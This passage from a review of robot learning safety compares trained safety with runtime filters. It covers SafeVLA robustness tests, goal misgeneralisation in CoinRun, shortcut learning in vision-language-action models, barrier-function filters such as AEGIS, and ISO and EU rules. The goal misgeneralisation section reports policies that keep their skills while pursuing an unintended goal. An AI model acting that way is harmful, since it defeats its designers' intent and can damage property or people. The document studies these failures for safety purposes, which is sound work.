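Averaged over the four altered conditions, the cost rose from 1.854 to 2.94 for finding an object and from 0.372 to 0.89 for picking one up. For fetching, it averaged 11.15, a rise of 24% or 38%, depending on which of the paper's two figures for the normal cost is right. Average success rates fell by at most about four percentage points.

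Zhang and colleagues call the effect on safety limited. That is fair in comparison with FLaRe, the version trained only for task reward, which averaged 12.36 violations when finding objects in normal houses. But SafeVLA, which had met the limit of 2.32 for that task in training, exceeded it in all four altered conditions, which in effect changed only how the houses looked.

The individual figures are probably noisy. When the robot picked things up, new colours alone made violations almost five times as common, but all three changes together hardly affected them.

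Tayal and Nambi ran a similar comparison between SafeVLA and ShieldVLA, their method that trains the robot to stay where it can still avoid harm. They measured average costs before and after changing both colours and lighting.

| Environment | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 14.6 → 22.7 | 6.9 → 10.7 |
| Household navigation | 1.82 → 3.27 | 1.44 → 0.77 |
| Household fetching | 8.98 → 12.66 | 5.50 → 7.18 |

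ShieldVLA had the lower cost in every comparison. On the wheeled robot, cost rose by 55% for both ShieldVLA and SafeVLA, so ShieldVLA's advantage there came from its lower initial cost, not greater robustness. In household navigation, ShieldVLA's cost fell by almost half, while SafeVLA's rose by 80%.

Tayal and Nambi explain that unfamiliar images make the safety critic more cautious, so the policy switches to recovery earlier. But the finished policy runs without the critic, so this explanation could hold only if the policy itself had learned to act more cautiously when images look unfamiliar. The experiment did not test whether it had.

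Noisy sensors can reduce safety more than changed colours. GS and colleagues tested another simulated car policy, also trained with a Lagrange multiplier, and counted an episode as unsafe if its total cost exceeded 100. Without noise, 3.7% of episodes were unsafe. Adding noise scaled to 5% or 10% of each sensor reading's range raised this to between 18% and 20%. The rate stayed at about 4% when the same amount of noise was added to the motor commands instead, or when the car's mass and friction were changed by up to a quarter.

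For a car trained without a cost limit, sensor noise reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 19.5% to about 14%, but it also raised the task failure rate from zero to at least 70%. A tester who recorded only safety would have wrongly concluded that the noise helped.

The usual remedy is to vary the appearance of scenes during training. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, altered the look of recorded episodes and trained VLAs to predict features of the future scene that stay the same despite such changes. Average success on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark with altered scenes, was 69.1%, 11.4 percentage points above the best alternative. These scores measure task completion, so a robot that handles altered scenes better may still knock things over.

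### Impossible tasks and unfamiliar instructions

A robot that cannot complete its task may keep trying until it damages something. Zhang and colleagues created scenes with new goals and unfamiliar instructions in which every model's success rate was close to zero.

| Model | Average violations per episode |
|---|---|
| SPOC (imitation only) | 14.63 |
| FLaRe (reward only) | 71.68 |
| SafeVLA | 2.20 |

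FLaRe kept colliding with things while making no progress. SafeVLA typically explored cautiously for a while and then largely stopped moving. Some of SafeVLA's advantage therefore came from moving less rather than more carefully, but stopping is a sensible response to an impossible task. This is the most encouraging of the generalisation results, because nobody had to foresee exactly how the robot would fail.

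Rewording the instructions had a similar effect. When Zhang and colleagues replaced words with synonyms, FLaRe's success rate in finding objects fell from 82.2% to 57.0%, and its violations rose from 12.4 to 41.5 per episode. SafeVLA's success rate fell from 86.5% to 74.9%, while its violations rose only from 1.85 to 2.51. Garbled instructions reduced SafeVLA's success rate to 29.6%, but its violations rose only to 2.55.

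SafeVLA's violations increased most when Zhang and colleagues altered the structure of the instruction, more than doubling to 3.96. The success rate hardly changed, at 82.9% of episodes, so a tester could not have predicted the increase from it.

The researchers also tested SafeVLA in 81 types of scene that differed from the training houses, such as shops and hospitals. It averaged 1.0 violations per episode, compared with 10.5 for FLaRe. However, its success rate was only 39%, less than half its rate in ordinary houses, so its caution carried over better than its skill.

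### Hazards that the cost left out

A policy has no reason to avoid a hazard that never added to its cost, unless avoiding some other hazard happens to help. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by asking GPT-4, a language model, to look through the robots' unsafe behaviour and propose new categories. They chose five: misusing electrical appliances, moving pointlessly, getting stuck in doorways, knocking objects down and hitting walls. SafeVLA had 0.53 of these violations per episode, compared with 9.65 for SPOC and 11.14 for FLaRe. (FLaRe's five published categories add up to only 8.15, which would still be 15 times SafeVLA's figure.)

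However, between 95% and 100% of the violations in each new category also broke one of the original five rules. For example, a robot that hits a wall has often also collided with something in a confined space. The training cost had already penalised nearly all this behaviour, so the experiment provides little evidence about hazards that the cost omits, such as a robot parking in front of a fire exit, which breaks none of the ten rules.

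### Learning the wrong lesson from a correct reward

A policy can also fail when the reward and cost are both right, if pursuing a simpler goal gave the same results in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a policy keeps its skills in new conditions but behaves as if it had a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the policy no longer does anything sensible.

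Their best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved it, the character usually ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles. The reward was always for reaching the coin, but going right earned just as much during training and was apparently easier to learn.

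In another test, a character earned a reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. The training had not determined whether shape or colour mattered.

The safety equivalent is a cup robot that trains in kitchens where plates always stand on the left of the counter. During training, the robot avoids the same penalties whether it learns to keep away from plates or from the left side. If it learns to avoid the left side, then in a house with plates on the right it may reach smoothly for a cup and hit them. Langosco and colleagues argue that such failures can be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable system can use its skills to reach very bad states.

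A few examples that separate the two goals can help a lot. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the CoinRun training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for the character to find coins anywhere. A little variety isn't always enough, though. In a maze where the character had to reach cheese near the upper right corner, it kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large area.

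Ordinary training does little to correct a mistake that rarely lowers the return. Suppose breaking a plate reduces the return by 1, and the plate stands on the right in one practice kitchen in 1,000. A policy that avoids the left side instead of the plate then loses at most 0.001 in average return. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training the policy to minimise its largest *regret* instead. Regret is the gap between the best possible return in a given layout and the policy's return there. In the kitchen with the plate on the right, the regret is 1 however rare that kitchen is. The designer still has to include such a kitchen among the possible layouts.

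### Shortcuts in large robot models

Researchers have recently found similar mistakes in VLAs, although these models often learn by copying demonstrations rather than from a reward. In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) describe a gripper that closes on nothing and lifts anyway, apparently because lifting always followed closing in the demonstrations. They also found that a familiar noun can trigger the action it went with in training, even when the instruction uses a different verb. Such a robot might pick up a knife when asked to push it away.

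*APT* (2026) explains mathematically why copying can lead a model to ignore its instructions. If seeing the image leaves uncertainty ε about the instruction, the best policy that uses only the image has an average training loss at most ε higher than the best policy that uses both the image and the instruction.

Suppose that whenever a certain kitchen appears in the recordings, the instruction is "put the cup in the sink" 99% of the time and "put the cup on the table" 1% of the time. Measured as entropy, the uncertainty is

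ε = −0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.056.

If the two instructions were equally common, it would be 0.69. In the first case, a model that always puts the cup in the sink has only a slightly higher training loss, and because ignoring the instruction is simpler, training tends towards that solution. The remedy is to record different instructions in the same scene.

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) tested models in scenes where a familiar visual cue suggested one task but the instruction specified another. The ordinary model followed the cue. Removing such cues during training made the model more likely to follow the instruction.

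A robot can also learn the opposite shortcut, from the instruction straight to a movement. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes how an instruction can lead a robot to repeat a familiar path or return to a familiar location from the demonstrations, despite what the camera shows. The robot might then reach for the place where the cup usually stood, regardless of what is there now. The paper's method makes the movement depend more on the image and less directly on the instruction while the robot operates. Just making the model more sensitive to language could worsen this problem.

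These experiments measured whether the robot did the right thing, not whether it caused harm, so their link to safety is an inference. They still weaken the case for relying on more data alone. Liu, Sima and colleagues found that more demonstrations of the same kind can raise the success rate without removing the shortcuts. They therefore added deliberate disturbances to the training and separately scored how much a model depends on shortcuts.

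### Finding the cause of a failure

If the cup robot knocks over a vase in a new house, the fix depends on the cause. The cost function may have left out vases, the training may have included too few scenes like this one, or the robot may have failed to recognise the vase.

| Cause | How to check | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong cost | Calculate the training cost of the recorded episode. It is low despite the damage. | Change the cost and retrain. |
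| Right cost, too few cases | The cost is high. The robot still hits the vase when the scene has familiar colours and lighting, but avoids it when the vase stands in a familiar place. | Add scenes with vases in varied places. |
| Right policy, misled by perception | The cost is high. The robot avoids the vase in the same position once the scene has familiar colours and lighting. | Improve the sensors or vary appearance in training. |

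The tester should check the cost function first, because more training with a wrong cost function will not help. GS and colleagues follow this order. They first test the policy without noise and score it by the buyer's own safety rules, which may differ from those the supplier used in training. They then add noise and change the conditions.

This check is less reliable if the cost function was learned from data. *GIFT* (2026), which studies rewards learned from people, points out that a learned reward may respond unpredictably to objects that were not in its training examples. A learned cost could likewise give a broken vase a low score because the vase is unfamiliar. The tester therefore needs a separate measurement or a person's judgement of the damage.

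The tester should change only one thing at a time to separate failures caused by cases missing from training from those caused by poor perception. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does this for instructions. In its training scenes, the red object always required a downward movement. In the test, the red object was at the top, so the robot had to combine a familiar colour with a familiar upward movement. The robot had already practised both movements, so a failure meant that it had not followed the instruction, not that it could not move correctly.

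Such tests are easiest in a simulator, where the tester can restore the original colours without moving the vase. In a real house, the tester can change the lighting or cover a patterned tablecloth but cannot reproduce the training scene exactly. The failure may also come from errors in the simulated physics. The tester can check for these by replaying the robot's recorded commands in the simulator and comparing the simulated movements with the real ones.

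The causes can also overlap. Poor perception may come from too few training examples with that kind of vase or lighting. A VLA may also have no separate output that shows whether it recognised the vase.

Results from Zhang and colleagues show why it is worth checking whether poor perception is to blame for a robot's safety violations. They used a box to mark the target object's exact position in the image for two versions of SPOC, the imitation-trained model. One version's success rate in finding objects rose from 38.0% to 84.9%, but its violations per episode hardly changed, from 17.6 to 17.5. The other's success rate rose from 58.4% to 81.5%, and its violations increased from 14.6 to 23.5. Trouble seeing the target explained many of the failed searches but not the collisions. However, the boxes marked only the target, so the robots may still have failed to recognise the obstacles they hit.

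## Safety learned in training compared with safeguards at run time

Most of those repairs require retraining the policy. A runtime filter corrects commands while the robot operates, so it can block a dangerous one even if no one knows why the policy chose it.

### Slowing down before a wall

Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a quantity h that is zero or positive in the states the robot may occupy and negative everywhere else. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, give the condition that each command has to meet, which in its simplest form is

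rate of change of h ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The robot may approach the boundary, but only more and more slowly as h shrinks.

Let h be the distance in metres from a wheeled robot to a wall, and let α be 0.5 per second. Driving at the wall at speed v reduces h by v metres every second, so the condition becomes v ≤ 0.5h. The robot may approach at up to 0.5 m/s when the wall is 1 m away, and at up to 0.1 m/s when it is 0.2 m away.

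The filter picks the permitted command closest to the one the policy proposed. Suppose that, 1 m from the wall, the policy commands 0.8 m/s towards it and 0.3 m/s sideways. The filter cuts the first speed to 0.5 m/s and leaves the second alone. If the policy commands 0.4 m/s towards the wall, the filter changes nothing. Even if the policy always commands full speed, the robot takes 3.2 seconds to get from 1 m to 0.2 m, and in theory it never touches the wall.

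A real robot holds each command for a short time. At ten commands a second, it covers 5 cm in the first step and at most 5% of the remaining distance in each later step. If it held each command for more than two seconds, it could hit the wall before the filter acted again.

A *model predictive safety filter* simulates the robot's next moves and accepts a command only if some later sequence of commands would still bring the robot to a state known to be safe. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, explain that this does not require a barrier function but usually takes more computation while the robot runs.

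### What the guarantee depends on

The wall filter is safe only if three assumptions hold.

The first is correct sensing. If the sensor overstates every distance by 20 cm, it still reports 0.2 m when the robot reaches the wall. The filter then permits 0.1 m/s, and the robot hits the wall at that speed.

The filter also needs a correct model of how the robot moves. Here it assumes that the robot travels at exactly the commanded speed. If a sloping floor adds 5 cm/s that the model leaves out, a robot commanded to stop at the wall will roll into it.

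Finally, the brakes must be strong enough. To follow the speed rule from 1 m away, the robot must at first decelerate at 0.25 m/s². A heavily loaded robot that can brake at only 0.1 m/s² needs 1.25 m to stop from 0.5 m/s, so it hits the wall at about 0.22 m/s. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that barrier functions do not guarantee that the required command is within the motors' limits. The engineer can fix this by including the braking distance in h, which makes the boundary resemble that of the braking car's safe set.

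### The case for filters

A safety filter checks every action the policy proposes, even in situations that training did not include. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a limit on expected cost is not enough where a single failure would be catastrophic.

An engineer can also check a filter separately from the policy. For the wall robot, that means checking one formula, a distance sensor and the brakes. The result still holds if someone later replaces the policy, whereas evidence from testing a policy applies only to the version tested.

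Adding a filter need not involve retraining. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, introduced AEGIS, a filter for existing vision-language-action models. It works in four stages:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the one object most likely to get in the robot's way.
2. An object detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras on two sides measure its shape.
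3. The software fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the object and another around the gripper.
4. A control barrier function keeps the two ellipsoids apart, changing the model's commands as little as possible.

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS with π0.5 in 1,600 episodes across 32 simulated scenarios with obstacles. The model controlled only the gripper's position in one setting, and both position and rotation in the other.

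| Setting | Method | Avoided the obstacle | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | π0.5 | 18.7% | 50.9% |
| Position only | π0.5 with AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% |
| Position and rotation | π0.5 | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| Position and rotation | π0.5 with AEGIS | 68.9% | 67.5% |

The paper's abstract reports improvements of 59.16% in obstacle avoidance and 17.25% in task success, which are percentage-point gains in the position-only setting. In relative terms, avoidance more than quadrupled and success rose by about a third. With rotation included, avoidance improved by 51.8 points and success by 9.7.

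Success rose because the unfiltered robot often knocked over an obstacle, which then blocked the target. But on the longest tasks in the setting with rotation, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that the filter can push the arm into positions rare in the model's training data, such as unusually high ones, where the model may behave erratically and never return to the task.

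The robot still hit the obstacle in 22% to 31% of episodes, despite the mathematical guarantee. Hu and colleagues mainly blame perception errors. The first stage sometimes identified the wrong object, and the measured shape was sometimes misplaced or too small. The barrier also covers only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can still hit things. They also tried AEGIS on a real arm, but published those results as a video, without success or collision rates.

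AEGIS did much worse in the *SafeDojo* comparison, where it reduced safe completions in simulation and raised them only slightly on physical robots. Filters that work without retraining may still require a lot of adjustment for each robot and scene.

Li and colleagues point out that a correct run-time intervention may be useless if it comes too late. The barrier calculation in AEGIS takes only 0.36 milliseconds, but the robot receives a new command every 50 milliseconds, so an arm moving at 1 m/s travels 5 cm between commands.

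### The case for training

A filter can keep a robot safe and still leave it stuck. Suppose the cup is directly behind a pillar and the policy always heads straight for the cup. Near the pillar, the filter removes any motion toward the pillar. All of the robot's motion is in that direction, so it stops there permanently.

In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) study such unwanted resting points, along with endless loops. In simulated obstacle-avoidance problems, tuning the controller and its filter together could remove the resting points that had trapped the robot. Their method covers only linear controllers and systems with linear equations of motion, which are much simpler than a neural network driving an arm.

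The robot can also *chatter*, or move jerkily, when the policy keeps commanding it past a limit and the filter keeps stopping it. A policy trained in scenarios with pillars can avoid both problems by starting its turn several metres earlier.

Training can also cover hazards that nobody has a formula for. A barrier function needs a measurable quantity that marks the boundary between safe and unsafe. Distance to a wall works well, but there is no obvious equivalent for startling a person. A designer can still train the policy on examples of better and worse behaviour. The barrier can also be learned, as in VisionCBF, but then the filter can make the same kinds of mistakes as a learned policy.

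Yang and colleagues give practical reasons to train humanoids to act safely rather than rely on a runtime filter. These robots have little spare computing power, and their noisy estimates of their own position and speed make a filter hard to use. A policy trained with noisy readings can learn actions that are safe despite the noise.

### Training with the filter switched on

The two approaches can work together. If the filter is active during training, the policy can learn to avoid actions that the filter would correct.

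Oh and colleagues proved that this need not reduce the robot's final performance. Their *perfect filter* passes every action that keeps the robot in the safe set and replaces any other action with one that does. The policy can therefore still do anything a safe policy could, and it gains nothing by proposing an unsafe action. The best policy in the filtered environment, run with the same filter, gets as much reward as the best safe policy without one. In their simulated tests, policies trained with the filter had no violations during training, and their final performance matched or exceeded that of policies trained without it.

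The proof assumes that a perfect filter exists and that every training episode starts in the safe set. The wall filter is safe but far from perfect in this sense. A robot that can brake at 2 m/s² could safely move at 2 m/s when it is 1 m from the wall, but the filter holds it to 0.5 m/s, and more training with that filter would not recover the lost time.

An exact safe set is rarely available for a complicated robot, so researchers approximate it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) does this with a learned safety critic. Its safety filter searches for the action closest to the policy's proposal that the critic rates as safe, and switches to a learned fallback policy if it finds none. The protection therefore depends on the critic's accuracy. The task policy trains and operates with the same filter, so it learns strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides.

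### When someone removes the filter

A policy trained only with a filter may never learn to be safe without one. For the wall robot, commanding 0.8 m/s at a distance of 1 m has the same result as commanding 0.5 m/s, so ordinary reward does not favor the safer command.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured this with a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight within limits on position, speed and tilt. They filtered its actions during training, started each episode in a safe state, and subtracted from the reward a penalty proportional to the square of each correction. The highest possible return was 250.

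| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The policy with a weight of 1 performed best with the filter but was almost useless without it. Raising the weight to 10 reduced the filtered return by less than 2% and, on average, allowed the drone to fly the route without the filter. The filter was still needed to enforce the limits, because every policy in the table broke them without it, though higher weights led to fewer violations.

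Filtering also made training much safer. With a weight of 1, the drone broke a limit in 0.22% of training steps, compared with 82.8% for the policy trained with neither filter nor penalty. On a real drone, the return was 20% higher than with that policy, but only about 1.4% higher than with one trained using an ordinary penalty for violations.

Yang and colleagues aimed to train a policy that would be safe without the filter. During training, they filtered the policy's actions and added a safety reward with two parts. One is negative when the proposed command breaks the barrier condition, and the other falls as the proposed command gets further from the filtered one. They tested a simulated robot in 1,000 random obstacle layouts and counted a run as a success if the robot reached the goal without a collision.

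| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 51.4% |
| Safety reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with only the filter did worse when run without it than a policy trained without a filter. The safety reward produced nearly all of the improvement in unfiltered success. Adding the filter to the reward during training raised unfiltered success by less than one percentage point, or by about four points when the robots trained with random disturbances to their motion.

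The combined policy could arguably do without its runtime filter, but removing the filter raised its failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3% of layouts. Yang and colleagues also ran policies of this kind on a Unitree G1 humanoid without a runtime filter. The robot steered around obstacles when told to walk into them, and climbed stairs 30 cm high that a policy trained without the safety terms could not climb. The researchers do not report how many attempts the robot made.

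These results are another reason to test a policy with its filter off as well as on. The test with the filter off shows what would happen if, for example, a camera fault made the filter miss an obstacle.

### What robot safety standards require

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains the revision published in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation. Part 2 lists safety functions and gives each a default *performance level*, a grade from a to e for how reliably the function must work.

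| Mandatory function | What it must do | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Stop all hazardous machine functions | c |
| Protective stop | Stop the hazardous functions that protective devices control | d |
| Reduced speed | Keep speed at or below 250 mm/s | d |

A designer can depart from a default level but must then do a more thorough risk assessment. Part 2 also now contains ISO/TS 15066's limits on contact with people. The 200 N force limit in the SafeVLA-Bench rules comes from ISO/TS 15066.

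A trained policy alone almost certainly could not meet these requirements. An emergency stop has to work when the policy itself has failed. A policy that has learned to stay below 250 mm/s in nearly every episode can still exceed that speed, whereas a separate monitor enforces the limit by cutting the power.

The required reliability is also very hard to show by testing. According to KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, one way to meet the new minimum is a rate of dangerous failures below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one in 258 years of continuous operation. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 770 years of operation without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 robots could do it in about nine months, but the test would have to start again if the policy were retrained. Engineers calculate the rate for conventional safety circuits from component data, but no comparable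 data exist for a neural network's mistakes.

The cup robot falls outside this standard because the scope statement for Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public.

### What European law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive. *Webinar*, from the Swedish research institute RISE, gives 20 January 2027 as the date the regulation starts to apply. The EU recognised the new ISO 10218 under the old directive in September 2026, so a robot that follows the standard is currently presumed in law to meet the directive's requirements that the standard covers.

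The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* treats machine learning in safety functions as a higher risk but does not forbid it. It lists six categories of product that an independent body must assess. Two of these are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machinery with such systems built in. The wording could be read to include or exclude a network that stops learning before the robot is sold.

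The regulation defines a safety component as something sold separately that performs a safety function and that the machine can work without. A learned filter sold as an add-on could fit this definition, but a policy that moves the arm could not, because the robot does nothing without it. If the manufacturer relies on that policy to protect people, the robot may fall into the category for built-in systems. Relying on a conventional protective stop instead would probably avoid the extra assessment, which gives manufacturers a legal reason to keep a separate safeguard.

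On 24 July 2026, the EU published a law that again changes the rules for AI in machinery, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation. The technical requirements that the EU's AI Act places on high-risk systems will no longer apply directly to machinery, as EUROGIP explains. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the European Commission to write those requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and they should apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers may use standards developed for the AI Act to show that they comply.

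Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes, so the emergency brake never engages. Nobody can establish whether the sensors or the training data were at fault, because the system kept no record. The safeguard in this example is itself an AI, so using it at run time does not remove the problems of learned safety.
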